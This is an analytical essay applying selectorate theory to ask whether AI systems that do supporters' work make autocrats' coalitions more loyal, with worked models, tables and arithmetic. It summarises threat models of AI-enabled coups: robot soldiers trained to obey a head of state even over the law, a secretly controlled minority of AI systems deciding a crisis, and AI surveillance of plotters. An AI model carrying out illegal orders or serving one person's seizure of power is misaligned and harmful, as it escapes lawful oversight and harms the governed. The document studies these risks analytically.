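# Loyalty and replaceability in small ruling coalitions when AI can stand in for their members

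## Why rulers need supporters, and what it means to replace them

Every ruler depends on other people to stay in power. In a country without free elections, those people may be few: some generals, the head of the secret police, a handful of ministers, party secretaries or cousins. They do work that the ruler cannot do himself, and some of them, acting together, could replace him. If an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do that work, would a general or minister who knew this become more loyal to the ruler, or less?

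There are serious arguments for either answer, and both sides draw on selectorate theory, which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed around 2000 and set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that leaders want above all to stay in office. They then ask how many people a country's leader has to keep content, and how large a pool he can choose them from. They argue that these two numbers explain more about how a leader behaves than labels such as "monarchy" or "democracy" do.

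The selectorate (S) is the pool of people who have some say in choosing the leader, and from whom a leader can pick supporters. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in power. According to *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), a challenger who wants the leader's office must draw away enough of the leader's supporters to leave him short of a winning coalition, and must also assemble a winning coalition of his own.

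*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) includes Iraq under Saddam Hussein among its examples. Every adult Iraqi could vote, so Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues count the whole adult population as the selectorate. The winning coalition consisted of the Republican Guard and Saddam's kinsmen from the Tikriti clan. An Iraqi schoolteacher had a tiny chance of joining that coalition, but until he did, Saddam could ignore his opinion.

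Both groups are hard to count. In Carnegie Council's *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), the transcript of a talk by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, Smith recalls people arguing over whether seven or eight men really mattered in Kim Jong-il's North Korea. He puts the coalition that an American president needs at about 35 million voters. The researchers who developed the theory had to infer coalition size for their statistical work from general features of a country's institutions, such as whether the regime was military and how openly it recruited its chief executive. In 2001 they called these measures crude and primitive. Claims about how W changes in a particular regime therefore rest more on judgement than on measurement.

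A leader can reward supporters with private or public goods. Private goods, such as money, posts, monopolies and permission to be corrupt, reach only members of the coalition. Public goods, such as the rule of law or public health, benefit everyone in the country, including the leader's opponents. Which kind buys support more cheaply depends on the size of the coalition, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show with a simple example. Suppose $1,000 pays for a public good worth $20 to each inhabitant. Ten supporters would rather divide the money and get $100 each, but a hundred would get only $10 each and would rather have the public good. At fifty supporters, the two options are worth the same to each. In the Carnegie Council talk, Smith illustrated the effect of coalition size with the price of votes in sports federations. According to the allegations he cited, a vote cost about $800,000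 at FIFA, football's world governing body, where 12 votes decided who would host the World Cup, and about $200,000 at the International Olympic Committee, where a bidder needed about 55.

The leader can keep any revenue he does not have to spend on staying in power. These rents can be very large. Bueno de Mesquita put Kim Jong-il's personal fortune at $4 billion, in a country with an income per head below $1,000.

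Selectorate theory explains why the few well-placed people who keep a ruler in power often cannot demand much for their support. A challenger will promise them more than they now receive, but he needs their help only until he takes office. He can then choose his lasting coalition from the whole selectorate. If the coalition is small and the selectorate is large, a supporter who helped him will probably be left out and get nothing. The chance of this is the exclusion risk. A supporter who takes it seriously will stay with a leader who pays him modestly, because he values a modest income that is likely to last more than a large one that the challenger promises but is unlikely to deliver. The loyalty norm is this tendency of supporters to stay with the incumbent because a rival would probably drop them. It is strong when the leader needs only a small coalition and can draw it from a large selectorate.

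A new leader decides whom to keep partly by affinity, which is how much he likes or trusts a supporter apart from what that supporter does. (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat affinity as the supporter's attachment to the leader. Under either definition, a leader prefers people whom a rival would find hard to lure away.) Nobody knows the challenger's affinities before he takes power, so no defector can be sure of his place.

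The Soviet Union is the theory's standard case of a large pool. Almost any citizen had some chance of rising to prominence, which gave the ruling elite what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call "ready substitutes" for a disloyal member of the coalition. Smith thinks that rigged elections also help keep a dictator's supporters loyal, by reminding them how many other people could take their places. A theocracy that requires its supporters to have religious training, or a regime that requires them to be generals, has fewer possible replacements, so its leader finds it harder to keep their support. Being replaceable makes supporters loyal by weakening their bargaining position, so they want different institutions from the leader. The 2001 article infers that a leader with a free choice would combine a small coalition with a large selectorate, whereas members of the coalition would prefer a junta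 or a monarchy, where the pool is small, or a democracy, where the coalition is large.

Writers use "loyalty norm" in two senses. Some mean the behaviour, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do when they write that certain institutions induce a norm of loyalty. Others mean the ratio W/S, so that, confusingly, a low loyalty norm goes with very loyal supporters. The 2002 article by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also mistakenly describes W/S as the risk of exclusion, when it is the chance of inclusion and the risk of exclusion is 1 − W/S. Here the term always means the behaviour.

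### Work and the power to remove

To keep the mathematics manageable, the theory assumes that every member of the selectorate contributes equally to making a winning coalition, so there is no need to explain why the leader cannot do without a given person. The explanation matters a great deal for the question about AI, because there are two possible reasons and AI affects them differently.

A leader may need supporters for the work they do. Troops need a commander, ministries need administrators, and a regime that robs its population needs armed men. King Leopold II of Belgium owned the Congo Free State as his personal property from 1885 to 1908. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify his winning coalition there as the Force Publique, an armed force of fewer than 20,000 mostly African employees and 400 European officers. These men had no vote on who should own the Congo, but Leopold depended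 on them to force people at gunpoint to supply ivory and rubber.

A person may also hold a position that lets him remove the leader, regardless of the work he does. When Richard I of England died in 1199, 197 barons and the pope chose among three candidates for the throne. A bank's rules give its directors the right to dismiss the chief executive. In the Carnegie Council talk, Bueno de Mesquita used the same point to explain why Wall Street banks kept paying huge bonuses after taxpayers had rescued them. He argued that the money went to senior managers and directors, the small group who could depose the leadership, and that the public's anger had no effect on who kept his job.

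An AI stand-in is an AI system that does work for which the leader used to need a coalition member. It can take over a member's work without taking over the member's position. If software drafted every paper that a bank's board reads, for example, the chief executive would still need the board's votes. The coalition shrinks only where members' power to remove the leader came from their work. That was the case in Leopold's Congo, where machines that obeyed Leopold and could do what the Force Publique did would have left him needing hardly anyone there.

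Armies are a harder case, because an officer can usually threaten a ruler both by withholding his work and by using force. Bueno de Mesquita imagines how a senior Egyptian officer might have reasoned before Hosni Mubarak fell in 2011. The president was in his eighties, the Americans were cutting their aid, and there was unrest in the streets, so it might be wisest to wait and see whether the crowd could push him out. An officer who reasons this way brings a president down by withholding his work, and he would lose that option if a machine could police the streets in his place. But he also commands armed men, and as long as he keeps that command he can turn them on the palace, even if software does most of his staff work. Much therefore depends on whether the AI advises the commander or replaces him. Other threats have nothing to do with labour. Julius Caesar's killers needed only to get close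 to him. In Smith's telling, they were friends who had lost money when he eased the people's debts.

A ruler may need the work of people outside the winning coalition. Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups might use AI to seize power, makes this point in the podcast interview *46* (AXRP, 2025). His example is Ghana, where soldiers in power could not make the country function well without the cooperation of the rest of society. He suggests that sufficiently powerful AI might let a regime replace those people with automated systems. Clerks and engineers are outside the coalition because none of them can unseat a government alone, but they can cripple one if a great many refuse to work. Automation could free a ruler from that pressure while leaving him as dependent on his generals as before.

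### Replaced by whom, or by what

"Replaceable", like "essential", can mean more than one thing. In selectorate theory, it means replaceable by another person. The ruler dismisses one general and appoints another, who takes over the powers as well as the duties. The coalition stays the same size, and the new general expects to be paid and may also plot against the ruler. The ruler gains because the other generals demand less when they know they can be replaced too.

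AI might also enlarge the set of people who could do the job. Many jobs have few candidates because they require rare skill and experience, such as planning a military operation or running a central bank. If an AI adviser could supply most of what a career officer has learned in thirty years, a ruler might appoint a bodyguard or a nephew instead and lose little expertise. In the theory's terms, the selectorate would grow in practice while the coalition stayed the same size. A challenger could also draw on the larger pool, so the exclusion risk would rise. Formal rules can prevent this change. A junta that recruits only generals can't bring in a sergeant with a good AI adviser until it changes the rule.

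Replacement by AI is different because nobody inherits the post. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, raises the possibility that after a coup AI systems could replace even the loyal supporters who had carried it out, giving the new rulers an exceptionally stable and unaccountable hold on power. If those supporters' power came from their work, the ruler then has fewer people to satisfy. The selectorate does not grow, because an AI system is not a candidate for a share of the spoils. The people and firms that build, maintain, instruct or can switch off the AI stand-ins are the operators, and whether they in effect become members of the coalition is one of the main points in dispute.

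The exclusion risk, the chance that a rival would leave a supporter out after taking power, ties him to his current leader. A supporter also runs a dismissal risk, the chance that his current leader will drop him, and a high one gives him less reason to protect that leader. Both risks can be present in one regime. Lee (2018), in *Analyzing the political survival prospects of Kim Jong-un's North Korean regime*, applied selectorate theory to North Korea and checked the analysis in interviews with high-level defectors from the regime's key institutions. Lee counts the frequent co-optation of top aides among Kim's methods of survival and links his hold on power to an internal reign of terror, but warns that as the terror intensifies, a coup by members of the selectorate and the coalition cannot be ruled out. That is a judgement about one secretive country, and Lee does not put a probability on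 a coup. It is still relevant to AI, because a machine that could take a general's place under a rival could also take it under the present ruler, and so may raise both his exclusion risk and his dismissal risk.

There are three competing views of what happens when AI can stand in for a leader's supporters. The first is that supporters become even more afraid of losing their places under a rival, so they cling to their current leader, who can then pay them less and keep more. The second is that they start to fear the current leader will replace them, and become less loyal because they no longer expect him to reward loyalty. The third is that a leader who replaces officers and officials with machines comes to depend on the machines' operators instead.

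## How fear of exclusion holds a coalition together

All three views begin with a rival offering one of the leader's supporters a better-paid place than the one he has. Whether he should accept depends on what each place is worth over the years, and the 2002 article by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues formalizes this comparison as a game. The game explains why the supporter is loyal, but it also implies that his loyalty saves the leader less money than the phrase "cheap supporters" suggests.

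### The two offers

The game has infinitely many rounds, and in each one the government has revenue R. The leader first names his coalition, announces how much he will spend on public goods and how much on private goods for its members, and keeps the rest. A rival then names his own coalition and makes a counter-offer from the same revenue. Everyone in the selectorate chooses between the two simultaneously. The winner pays out what he promised for that round and faces a new rival in the next. The loser leaves the game permanently.

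To unseat a leader who has exactly W supporters, the rival has to win over only one of them. He can easily find the other W − 1 members of his own coalition among outsiders, who receive no private goods from the leader and lose nothing by changing sides. The outcome therefore depends on the insider who is least attached to the leader. The leader cannot give that person more than the others, because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that all members of a coalition get equal shares.

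Everyone knows how each member of the selectorate feels about the present leader, who has picked the W people who like him best. The rival will do the same once he is in office and affinities for him come to light. Every ordering of those affinities is equally likely, so anyone in the selectorate has a W/S chance of a lasting place, and the person whose defection put the new leader in power has no better chance than the rest. The affinities can be vanishingly small and still produce this result, because all they do is settle whom the new leader keeps. (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set aside the case of very strong affinities, in which a leader could hold his coalition together by affection alone and pay it nothing.)

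The rival will spend all of R in his first round if he has to, because office is worth having even with an empty treasury. From the second round on, he will be in the same position as the leader is now, and will likewise pay as little as he can to W people of his own choosing.

### The survival condition

The discount factor δ (delta) measures a supporter's patience. It is the value to him today of one unit of benefit received next round. If δ is 0.9, $100 next round is worth $90 to him now, and $100 every round forever, starting now, is worth $1,000. In general, such an income of one unit per round is worth 1/(1 − δ).

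The leader spends m in each round. If he spends it as well as he can on a coalition of W people, each member gets a benefit v(m) and everyone outside gets u(m), the benefit from public goods alone. A supporter who stays gets v(m) in every round, plus a, the value he places on having this particular leader in office. A supporter who defects gets v(R) once, because the rival spends everything, R, in his first round. After that he gets v(m) in every round if the new leader keeps him and u(m) if not. The supporter has no reason to expect to like or dislike the rival more than average, so he counts his affinity for the rival as zero.

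The leader survives if staying is worth at least as much as defecting to his least attached supporter. He has no reason to pay more than that, so he spends just enough to make the two equal. After some rearranging, this gives the survival condition, which is equation 1 in the article by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues:

(1 − δW/S) · v(m) − (1 − δ) · v(R) − δ(1 − W/S) · u(m) + a = 0

Its four terms have the following meanings.

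- (1 − δW/S) · v(m) is the benefit of belonging to the leader's coalition, less the part that the supporter could expect to recover later under the rival. The smaller his chance of a lasting place with the rival, the less he subtracts.
- (1 − δ) · v(R) is the rival's opening offer of the whole revenue, converted from a single payment into an equivalent income per round.
- δ(1 − W/S) · u(m) is the consolation for exclusion. A defector whom the new leader drops still drives on the roads and enjoys whatever rule of law there is.
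- a is the supporter's affinity for the present leader. If he likes the leader, he will stay for a little less.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive from this condition that the leader's spending rises with revenue, because a rival who would inherit more revenue can make a larger opening offer. Spending also rises with W, because a larger coalition gives a defector a better chance of a lasting place with the rival. He also loses less if he fails to get one, because a leader with a large coalition relies more on public goods. Spending falls as S grows, because a larger selectorate makes a lasting place less likely.

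The amount the leader must give his supporters also falls as δ rises, so patient supporters get less. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that "patience is not a virtue". The leader's whole advantage lies in the future, where he can guarantee a place in the coalition and the rival can offer only a chance of one. The more his supporters care about the future, the less he has to give them now. In most theories of cooperation, by contrast, people who care about the future do well, because they resist quick gains that would spoil a lasting arrangement.

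Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that the link between large coalitions and public goods depends on a few odd modelling choices that selectorate theory's core assumptions do not justify. Leaders of more inclusive regimes may instead favour club goods, which a group can share while keeping others out. Arena and Nicoletti still think the size of the winning coalition matters, and their objection concerns broad regimes more than the private payments that hold a small coalition together.

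All of this applies when W is no more than about half of S, as it is in any small ruling coalition. If the rival needs a supermajority, the leader can survive by keeping enough supporters to block it. If the rival needs 80 supporters out of 100, for example, the leader is safe with 21. Raising W then makes it easier for the leader to survive, and the effects of W and S on his spending reverse.

The leader never falls in this game, because he can always find a level of spending that satisfies the condition. The model therefore does not predict how often real leaders lose office. To connect it to real leaders' survival, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conjecture that a leader who spends little on his coalition can build up a reserve and use it to reward loyal supporters in a crisis. This is plausible, but it does not follow from the equation.

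### What a loyal coalition costs

The size of these effects is easiest to see if the leader provides only private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not work out this case, so the figures that follow are new arithmetic based on their condition. Suppose that supporters value money in proportion to its amount, that outsiders get nothing, and that affinities are negligible. Then v(m) is m/W, u(m) and a are zero, and the survival condition reduces to:

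m = R(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S)

With δ at 0.9, the leader must spend 18.2% of revenue if the coalition is half the selectorate, 11.0% if it is a tenth, and 10.1% if it is a hundredth. The table gives the corresponding pay in a country with revenue of $1 billion a round.

| Selectorate (S) | Coalition (W) | W/S | Share of revenue spent | Pay per supporter per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 18.2% | $36,400 |
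| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 11.0% | $109,900 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 10.1% | $1,009,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 18.2% | $181,800 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10.1% | $100,900 |

However small W/S becomes, the leader must spend at least (1 − δ)R, which is 10% of revenue here, because the rival can always offer the whole treasury once. Even a defector who is certain to lose his place afterwards first collects his share of that treasury, so the leader has to pay him an income worth as much as that lump sum. The minimum share of revenue depends only on patience. If δ were 0.5, perhaps because everyone expected the country to collapse soon, the leader would have to spend at least half of his revenue, whatever the size of the coalition or the selectorate.

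Fear of exclusion still greatly reduces what a leader must pay his supporters. If a defector were certain of keeping his place under the rival, his future would be the same under either man, and only the present round would matter. The leader would then have to match the rival's offer in full and would keep nothing. A 50% risk of exclusion cuts the bill from 100% of revenue to 18.2%. Raising the risk to 90% takes off another seven percentage points, and going from 90% to 99% takes off less than one. A leader can reduce his current spending by at most a fraction δW/S by making his supporters easier to replace. If his coalition is already a tenth of the selectorate (W/S = 0.1), AI could save him at most 9% of his bill in this way.

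Suppose a leader with a selectorate of 10,000 cuts his coalition from 1,000 to 100. His total bill falls by about 8%, from $110 million to $101 million, but each remaining supporter's pay rises about ninefold, from $110,000 to just over $1 million. Pay rises because the rival also has fewer people to buy, so he can now offer each member of his coalition $10 million from the treasury instead of $1 million. A supporter in a tiny coalition is therefore very well paid, and is cheap only in the sense that each year he accepts about a tenth of what the rival offers.

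A larger selectorate lowers both the leader's total bill and what he must pay each supporter. With 1,000 supporters, a leader who can choose from 2,000 people must pay each supporter about $182,000. If he can choose from 10,000, he pays each $110,000, and from 100,000, $101,000. Coalition members therefore gain when the pool is small, as in a junta or a monarchy.

Coalition members may also welcome a purge if they survive it. When the leader provides only private goods, pay per head rises steadily as the coalition shrinks from half the selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues plot an example that includes public goods, with a selectorate of 1,000. Members' welfare falls as the coalition grows, reaches a low point and then rises, because the leader has to spend more in total and everyone shares the public part. They use this curve to explain how kings and courtiers came into conflict.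 Courtiers in a small court agree with the king that it should stay small. Once the court has grown past the low point, each courtier's private share is already small, and he does better if the court grows further and the king has to work harder for its support.

### Whether the rival pays first

Many people learn selectorate theory from a simpler version with only one round and no floor. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, presents it in the lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*. As before, a defector has a W/S chance of belonging to the rival's coalition, but here the rival chooses his coalition before he pays anyone. If he spends all his revenue on private goods, each member gets R/W, so a defector's expected gain is W/S times R/W, or R/S. The leader only has to match R/S for each of his W supporters, for a total of (W/S)R.

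In their review of the field, *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) reach the same result. The leader keeps R(1 − W/S), and a rival would have to offer S/W times what the leader pays to win anyone over. If W/S is 0.01, the rival would have to offer a hundred times as much, which is more than the treasury holds.

In the one-round version, a leader with a selectorate of 10,000 who cuts his coalition from 1,000 to 100 reduces his bill from 10% of revenue to 1%, because R/S does not depend on W and each supporter still gets $100,000. When the coalition is a tenth of the selectorate, the bill is 10% of revenue in the one-round version and 11.0% in the repeated game, so it is easy to overlook how much the two differ for smaller coalitions. Anyone relying on the one-round formula would expect the cut to save nine-tenths of the bill, but in the repeated game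 it saves 8%.

(The last slide about the results in *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* states that the leader's rents decrease as the selectorate grows. This must be a slip. By the formula on the earlier slides, a larger S lowers the bill, so rents rise.)

The one-round version changes the 2002 model as well as shortening it. In the 2002 model, exclusion saves the leader money only because it threatens a supporter's later income. If δ is zero, nobody cares about the future, and the leader has to spend his entire revenue to match the rival. In the one-round version, exclusion threatens the first payment too. Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that this is somewhat inconsistent, since the rival can commit to paying a certain amount but not to paying it to any particular person. They point out that the problem disappears in the game with endless rounds, where the rival pays the people who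 bring him to power before they learn whether he will keep them.

The choice between the two versions therefore depends on whether the people who carry out a coup get paid before the new ruler can discard them. A colonel whose troops occupy the treasury can probably secure his own payment, but an official who has passed the plotters some documents is in a weaker position. As Gehlbach and colleagues stress, dictatorships have no independent authority that could enforce a promise, so a ruler who is free to drop a helper next year may also be free to withhold the first payment. The model can allow for uncertainty about that payment. If a defector thinks there is only an even chance that the rival will make it, and otherwise reasons as before, the amount the leader must pay is half of what the 2002 condition requires, and the floor falls from 10% of revenue to 5%. If the chance of payment is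 as low as W/S, the floor disappears.

A rival whom nobody trusts can also promise public goods, which he cannot withhold from individuals. In *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, a public good costs p and is worth one unit to everyone in the country. The leader provides it only if p is less than W, whereas the rival offers it whenever p is less than S. The rival does so because his private rewards would reach a given supporter only with probability W/S, while a public good such as clean water would certainly reach him. If the public good costs more than W but less than S, the rival promises public goods while the leader relies on private ones. The leader must then spend slightly more to compensate his supporters for the public good they would get under the rival.

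A new ruler takes years to learn everyone's affinities. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues acknowledge this, but to keep the mathematics simple they assumed that he learns them at once. Until he has learned them, the members of his coalition cannot be sure of their places, and his own position is insecure. This helps to explain why autocrats who survive their first few years in office often stay until old age or illness removes them. In Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), the transcript of a talk at Harvard, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita described newer work on the same process. A leader occasionally reshuffles his coalition and removes the people he distrusts. Members who have survived several reshuffles expect to survive the next, so he can keep their support with smaller rewards. By the same reasoning, a supporter who fears that his own leader will dismiss him must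 be given larger rewards, and the second view starts from this point.

### How many supporters have to defect

In the 2002 model, the leader never wants more than W supporters. Extra supporters cost money and do not make a rival's task any harder, because the rival needs W backers anyway and can recruit more of them from inside the coalition and fewer from outside.

This changes if the rival can bring the leader down without a coalition of his own. In an appendix, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider a rule under which the leader falls as soon as fewer than W people support him. If he has only W supporters, one defector is enough, and the rival can offer that person the entire revenue. The leader would have to match this offer for every member of his coalition, since any of them might defect. With private goods only, a selectorate of 10,000, a W of 100 and a δ of 0.9, matching it would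 cost him about ten times his revenue.

So the leader takes on spare supporters. By the same arithmetic, he does best with about 1,050 supporters in total, although he needs only 100. A rival then has to win over about 950 people and split the treasury among them. The leader pays his supporters 12.2% of revenue, or about $116,000 each. Spare supporters make one another replaceable even before a rival appears, because none of them can bring the leader down alone. That protection is worth far more to him than the last few percentage points of exclusion risk.

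The assumption of equal shares hides the same danger in the original game. Outsiders would join the rival for a token sum, since they get even less now. A rival who could pay people different amounts would give outsiders that sum and offer nearly all of R to the one insider he needs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues rule out unequal payments to keep the mathematics tractable, but real plotters can bargain separately with a tank commander and a postal clerk.

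It is often unclear which rule a real country follows. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an assessment of selectorate theory's usefulness for studying autocracies, questions whether the concepts of selectorate and winning coalition are much help where formal institutions for transferring power are absent or irrelevant. In the model, every player knows the sizes of the winning coalition (W) and the selectorate (S). An officer in such a country has to guess, perhaps within a few hours, how many others would have to defect with him and how many people the new ruler could choose from.

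## The case that AI makes supporters more loyal and leaders richer

Imagine a president who relies on a thousand officers and officials and could have chosen them from a selectorate of 10,000. AI systems then become available that can do most of their work, for him or any successor. A colonel thinking of joining a plot has to consider his chance of a lasting place under the new ruler. Without AI, the new ruler would need a thousand people, so the colonel's chance would be one in ten. With AI, the new ruler would need only a hundred, and the chance would fall to one in a hundred. The colonel also has less to bargain with, because the president could manage without him. On the first view, he will therefore stay loyal and accept less, and the president will keep more of the country's revenue.

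The first claim comes straight from selectorate theory and concerns the colonel's fear that a rival would drop him. The second is that a machine that does his work takes away his means of hurting the president, whether or not he is afraid. People who write about AI and political power have mostly made the second claim, and few have connected it with the first.

### Who makes the argument

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid technological progress would bring, comes closest to selectorate theory. It cites *The Logic of Political Survival* for the point that even dictators need a coalition to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and that its members can abandon or overthrow a leader who disappoints them. The paper argues that a dictator would no longer depend on these people if AI that followed his commands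 could perform the key functions of the state. He could suppress revolts with an army and a police force of drones and robots.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect such a regime to last. Religions and constitutions survive for centuries partly because people can copy their texts unchanged, and a regime could store and copy its AI supporters in much the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse write in one place that the leader would need no coalition and in another that he would need a much smaller one. These two cases differ greatly in the model, as the arithmetic below shows. They take the idea that leaders need coalitions from selectorate theory, but they do not use the loyalty norm in their argument.

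Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reach a similar conclusion in the Forethought report without using selectorate theory. They cite Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) for the claim that dictators depend on other people. They argue that a leader must earn and keep the allegiance of human staff, whereas developers could build an AI workforce that serves one person. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts and can operate both computers and robots, which was far beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025.

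They do not think such systems would be slavishly loyal by default, because the public would press for machines that obey the law. But leaders have the motive and the authority to press for obedience to themselves, and a war or other emergency would reduce scrutiny. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers as tension rises with a foreign power. The head of state insists that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out illegal orders.

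"Loyal" has a different meaning here from the one it has in selectorate theory, where the loyalty norm describes people who could go over to a rival and choose not to. A robot soldier that obeys the president makes no such choice, because its developers have already determined whom it obeys. Davidson and his co-authors therefore predict that the loyalty of human officers will matter less, which could be true whether those officers become more loyal, less loyal or stay the same.

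Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from states' dependence on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped to make states more inclusive. They point out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus, and that the possibility of a coup or an uprising restrains the worst abuses. Their account does not use selectorate theory. It would only partly reassure a dictator, because they fear that AI will weaken human influence over the state and think politicians may lose control of important decisions too.

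In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a worse outcome, which he considers unlikely but possible. Capable AI and humanoid robots would end the mutual dependence of financial capital, skilled people and labour. Elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income. This is a reason to expect less spending on public goods, but the argument is about elites and everyone else. The colonel belongs to the elite, so it leaves open whether the president could pay him less.

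### What supporters can withhold

The case for the first view is stronger when one considers what particular supporters can do to a leader today.

Officers can overthrow a ruler or stand aside while somebody else does, and Kulveit and colleagues give these two dangers equal weight. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Rulers have gone to great lengths to escape these threats. According to *How Tyrants Fall*, Idi Amin murdered an estimated two-thirds of the Ugandan army.

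Standing aside is so dangerous because a coup can succeed with little active support, as Davidson explains in the AXRP interview, summarising Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, and if they must, they want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make every unit expect the coup to succeed. They may seize a radio station and announce that they have won, or tell a meeting of the top commanders that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can be enough, because even if the rest prefer the old ruler, none of them knows that the others do too, and it is risky to ask.

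A force of machines that fought for the incumbent regardless of who seemed to be winning would be immune to this tactic. Human officers who knew about this force would expect any coup to meet resistance, so they would have less reason to join one or to wait and see. This inference from Singh's account is perhaps the best reason to think that AI could make people more loyal, as well as making their loyalty less necessary. The machines would not have to be in the majority, but they would have to act. Davidson points out that if 90% of the systems did nothing during a constitutional crisis, a plotter who secretly controlled the other 10% could still win.

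How much leverage officers lose also depends on who has authority over the machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest in the Forethought report that junior officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, or that orders to a large group could require several people's approval. Anyone whose approval is required effectively remains in the winning coalition, even though machines do the fighting. A junta whose members distrusted one another might insist on such rules, but a secure dictator would have no reason to adopt them.

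Administrators can seldom overthrow anyone, but they can refuse, delay, reinterpret or leak. In 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy refused too. Nixon found a third official to carry out the order, but only by causing a public scandal. The Forethought report cites this episode as an example of human reluctance acting as a check on power.

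Replacing an AI official would attract much less attention. In February 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting group in the US government, was reportedly using AI to look for spending to cut. In response, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argued in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* that civil servants resist sudden change because there are so many of them and most outlast the president they serve. Written law always leaves room for judgement, and in a human bureaucracy many people exercise that judgement. If AI systems did the work, a president could swap one system for another or change its instructions. Changing a single prompt could redirect a welfare programme towards a favoured group, or an immigration agency towards new targets. Schneier and Sanders are writing about a democracy and do not mention selectorate theory, but an autocrat could do the same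 with fewer obstacles.

Most administrators are outside the winning coalition, so replacing them gives a leader more freedom to act without reducing the number of people he must keep loyal. The exception is when a minister is dangerous because thousands of those administrators answer to him. Kulveit and colleagues write that one attraction of AI officials is that they do not build independent power bases or take bribes, provided the state can control them. An autocrat may have mixed feelings about ending bribery, since permission to take bribes is one of the ways he rewards supporters. He could instead instruct the system to favour his friends' companies, which would be easier to stop than an official who had been taking bribes for years.

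Enforcers are the police officers, guards, censors and informers who control the population. They can refuse to shoot, ignore what they see or warn the people they are sent to arrest. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government cannot do too much harm to the groups it recruits enforcers from. In the AXRP interview, Davidson adds that a leader who wants more power today has to invent ideologies and justifications his staff can accept, because many of them have ethical standards and would object to very intrusive surveillance. An AI system would follow the same instructions with far fewer objections.

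Automated surveillance would also affect officers, who cannot join a coup without talking to someone. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI surveillance and lie detection to help authorities find coup plotters, as well as dissidents and terrorists. Automating enforcement would therefore make it harder for the leader's generals to conspire, in addition to removing his need for the enforcers' consent.

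### Three ways to put AI into the model

None of these writers calculates how much such changes would be worth to a leader. The figures below are new calculations for the same simple case, with only private goods, δ = 0.9 and revenue of $1 billion a round. They initially leave out the cost of the AI.

The model can represent AI as a change in how many people the incumbent and the challenger each need, a change in how many people could fill a post, or an advantage that only the incumbent has.

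| Case | Leader's coalition | Rival's coalition | Selectorate | Share of revenue spent | Pay per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11.0% | $109,900 |
| Leader and rival both have AI | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10.1% | $1,009,000 |
| AI lets more people fill a post | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 10.5% | $104,700 |
| Only the leader has AI | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.1% | $109,900 |

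If both men can use AI and need only a hundred people, as in the colonel's situation at the start of this section, a supporter's exclusion risk rises from 90% to 99%. As in the earlier example of a shrinking coalition, the president's bill falls only from 11.0% of revenue to 10.1%, and each remaining supporter costs him about nine times as much. Assuming the AI costs the same to run for whoever is in power, the president is better off only if it costs less than about 1% of revenue, or $10 million a round.

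In the second case, AI enlarges the pool of people who could fill the posts. Doubling the pool from 10,000 to 20,000 would cut pay per supporter by about 5%, and even an unlimited pool would cut it by only 9%. This is the only one of the three cases in which each supporter is paid less.

In the third case, the AI obeys only the incumbent, so he can rule with a hundred people while a rival still has to assemble a thousand. The rival has to divide the treasury among all of them and can offer each at most $1 million. The leader can therefore keep his hundred supporters by paying each what he paid before, and his total bill falls to $11 million, or 1.1% of revenue. He keeps 98.9% of revenue, compared with 89.0% without AI and 89.9% if the rival has AI too. Exclusive command of the AI adds about eleven times as much to his rents as AI that is available to both. He would gain from the AI as long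 as it cost him less than $99 million a round.

Exclusive command also makes the leader safer. Suppose everyone expects the regime to collapse within the year, so nobody gives any weight to later income (δ = 0). A leader without exclusive command then has to spend his entire revenue to match the rival. A leader with exclusive command can match the rival's offer of $1 million to each of his hundred supporters with 10% of his revenue, and can draw on the other 90% if he needs to offer more.

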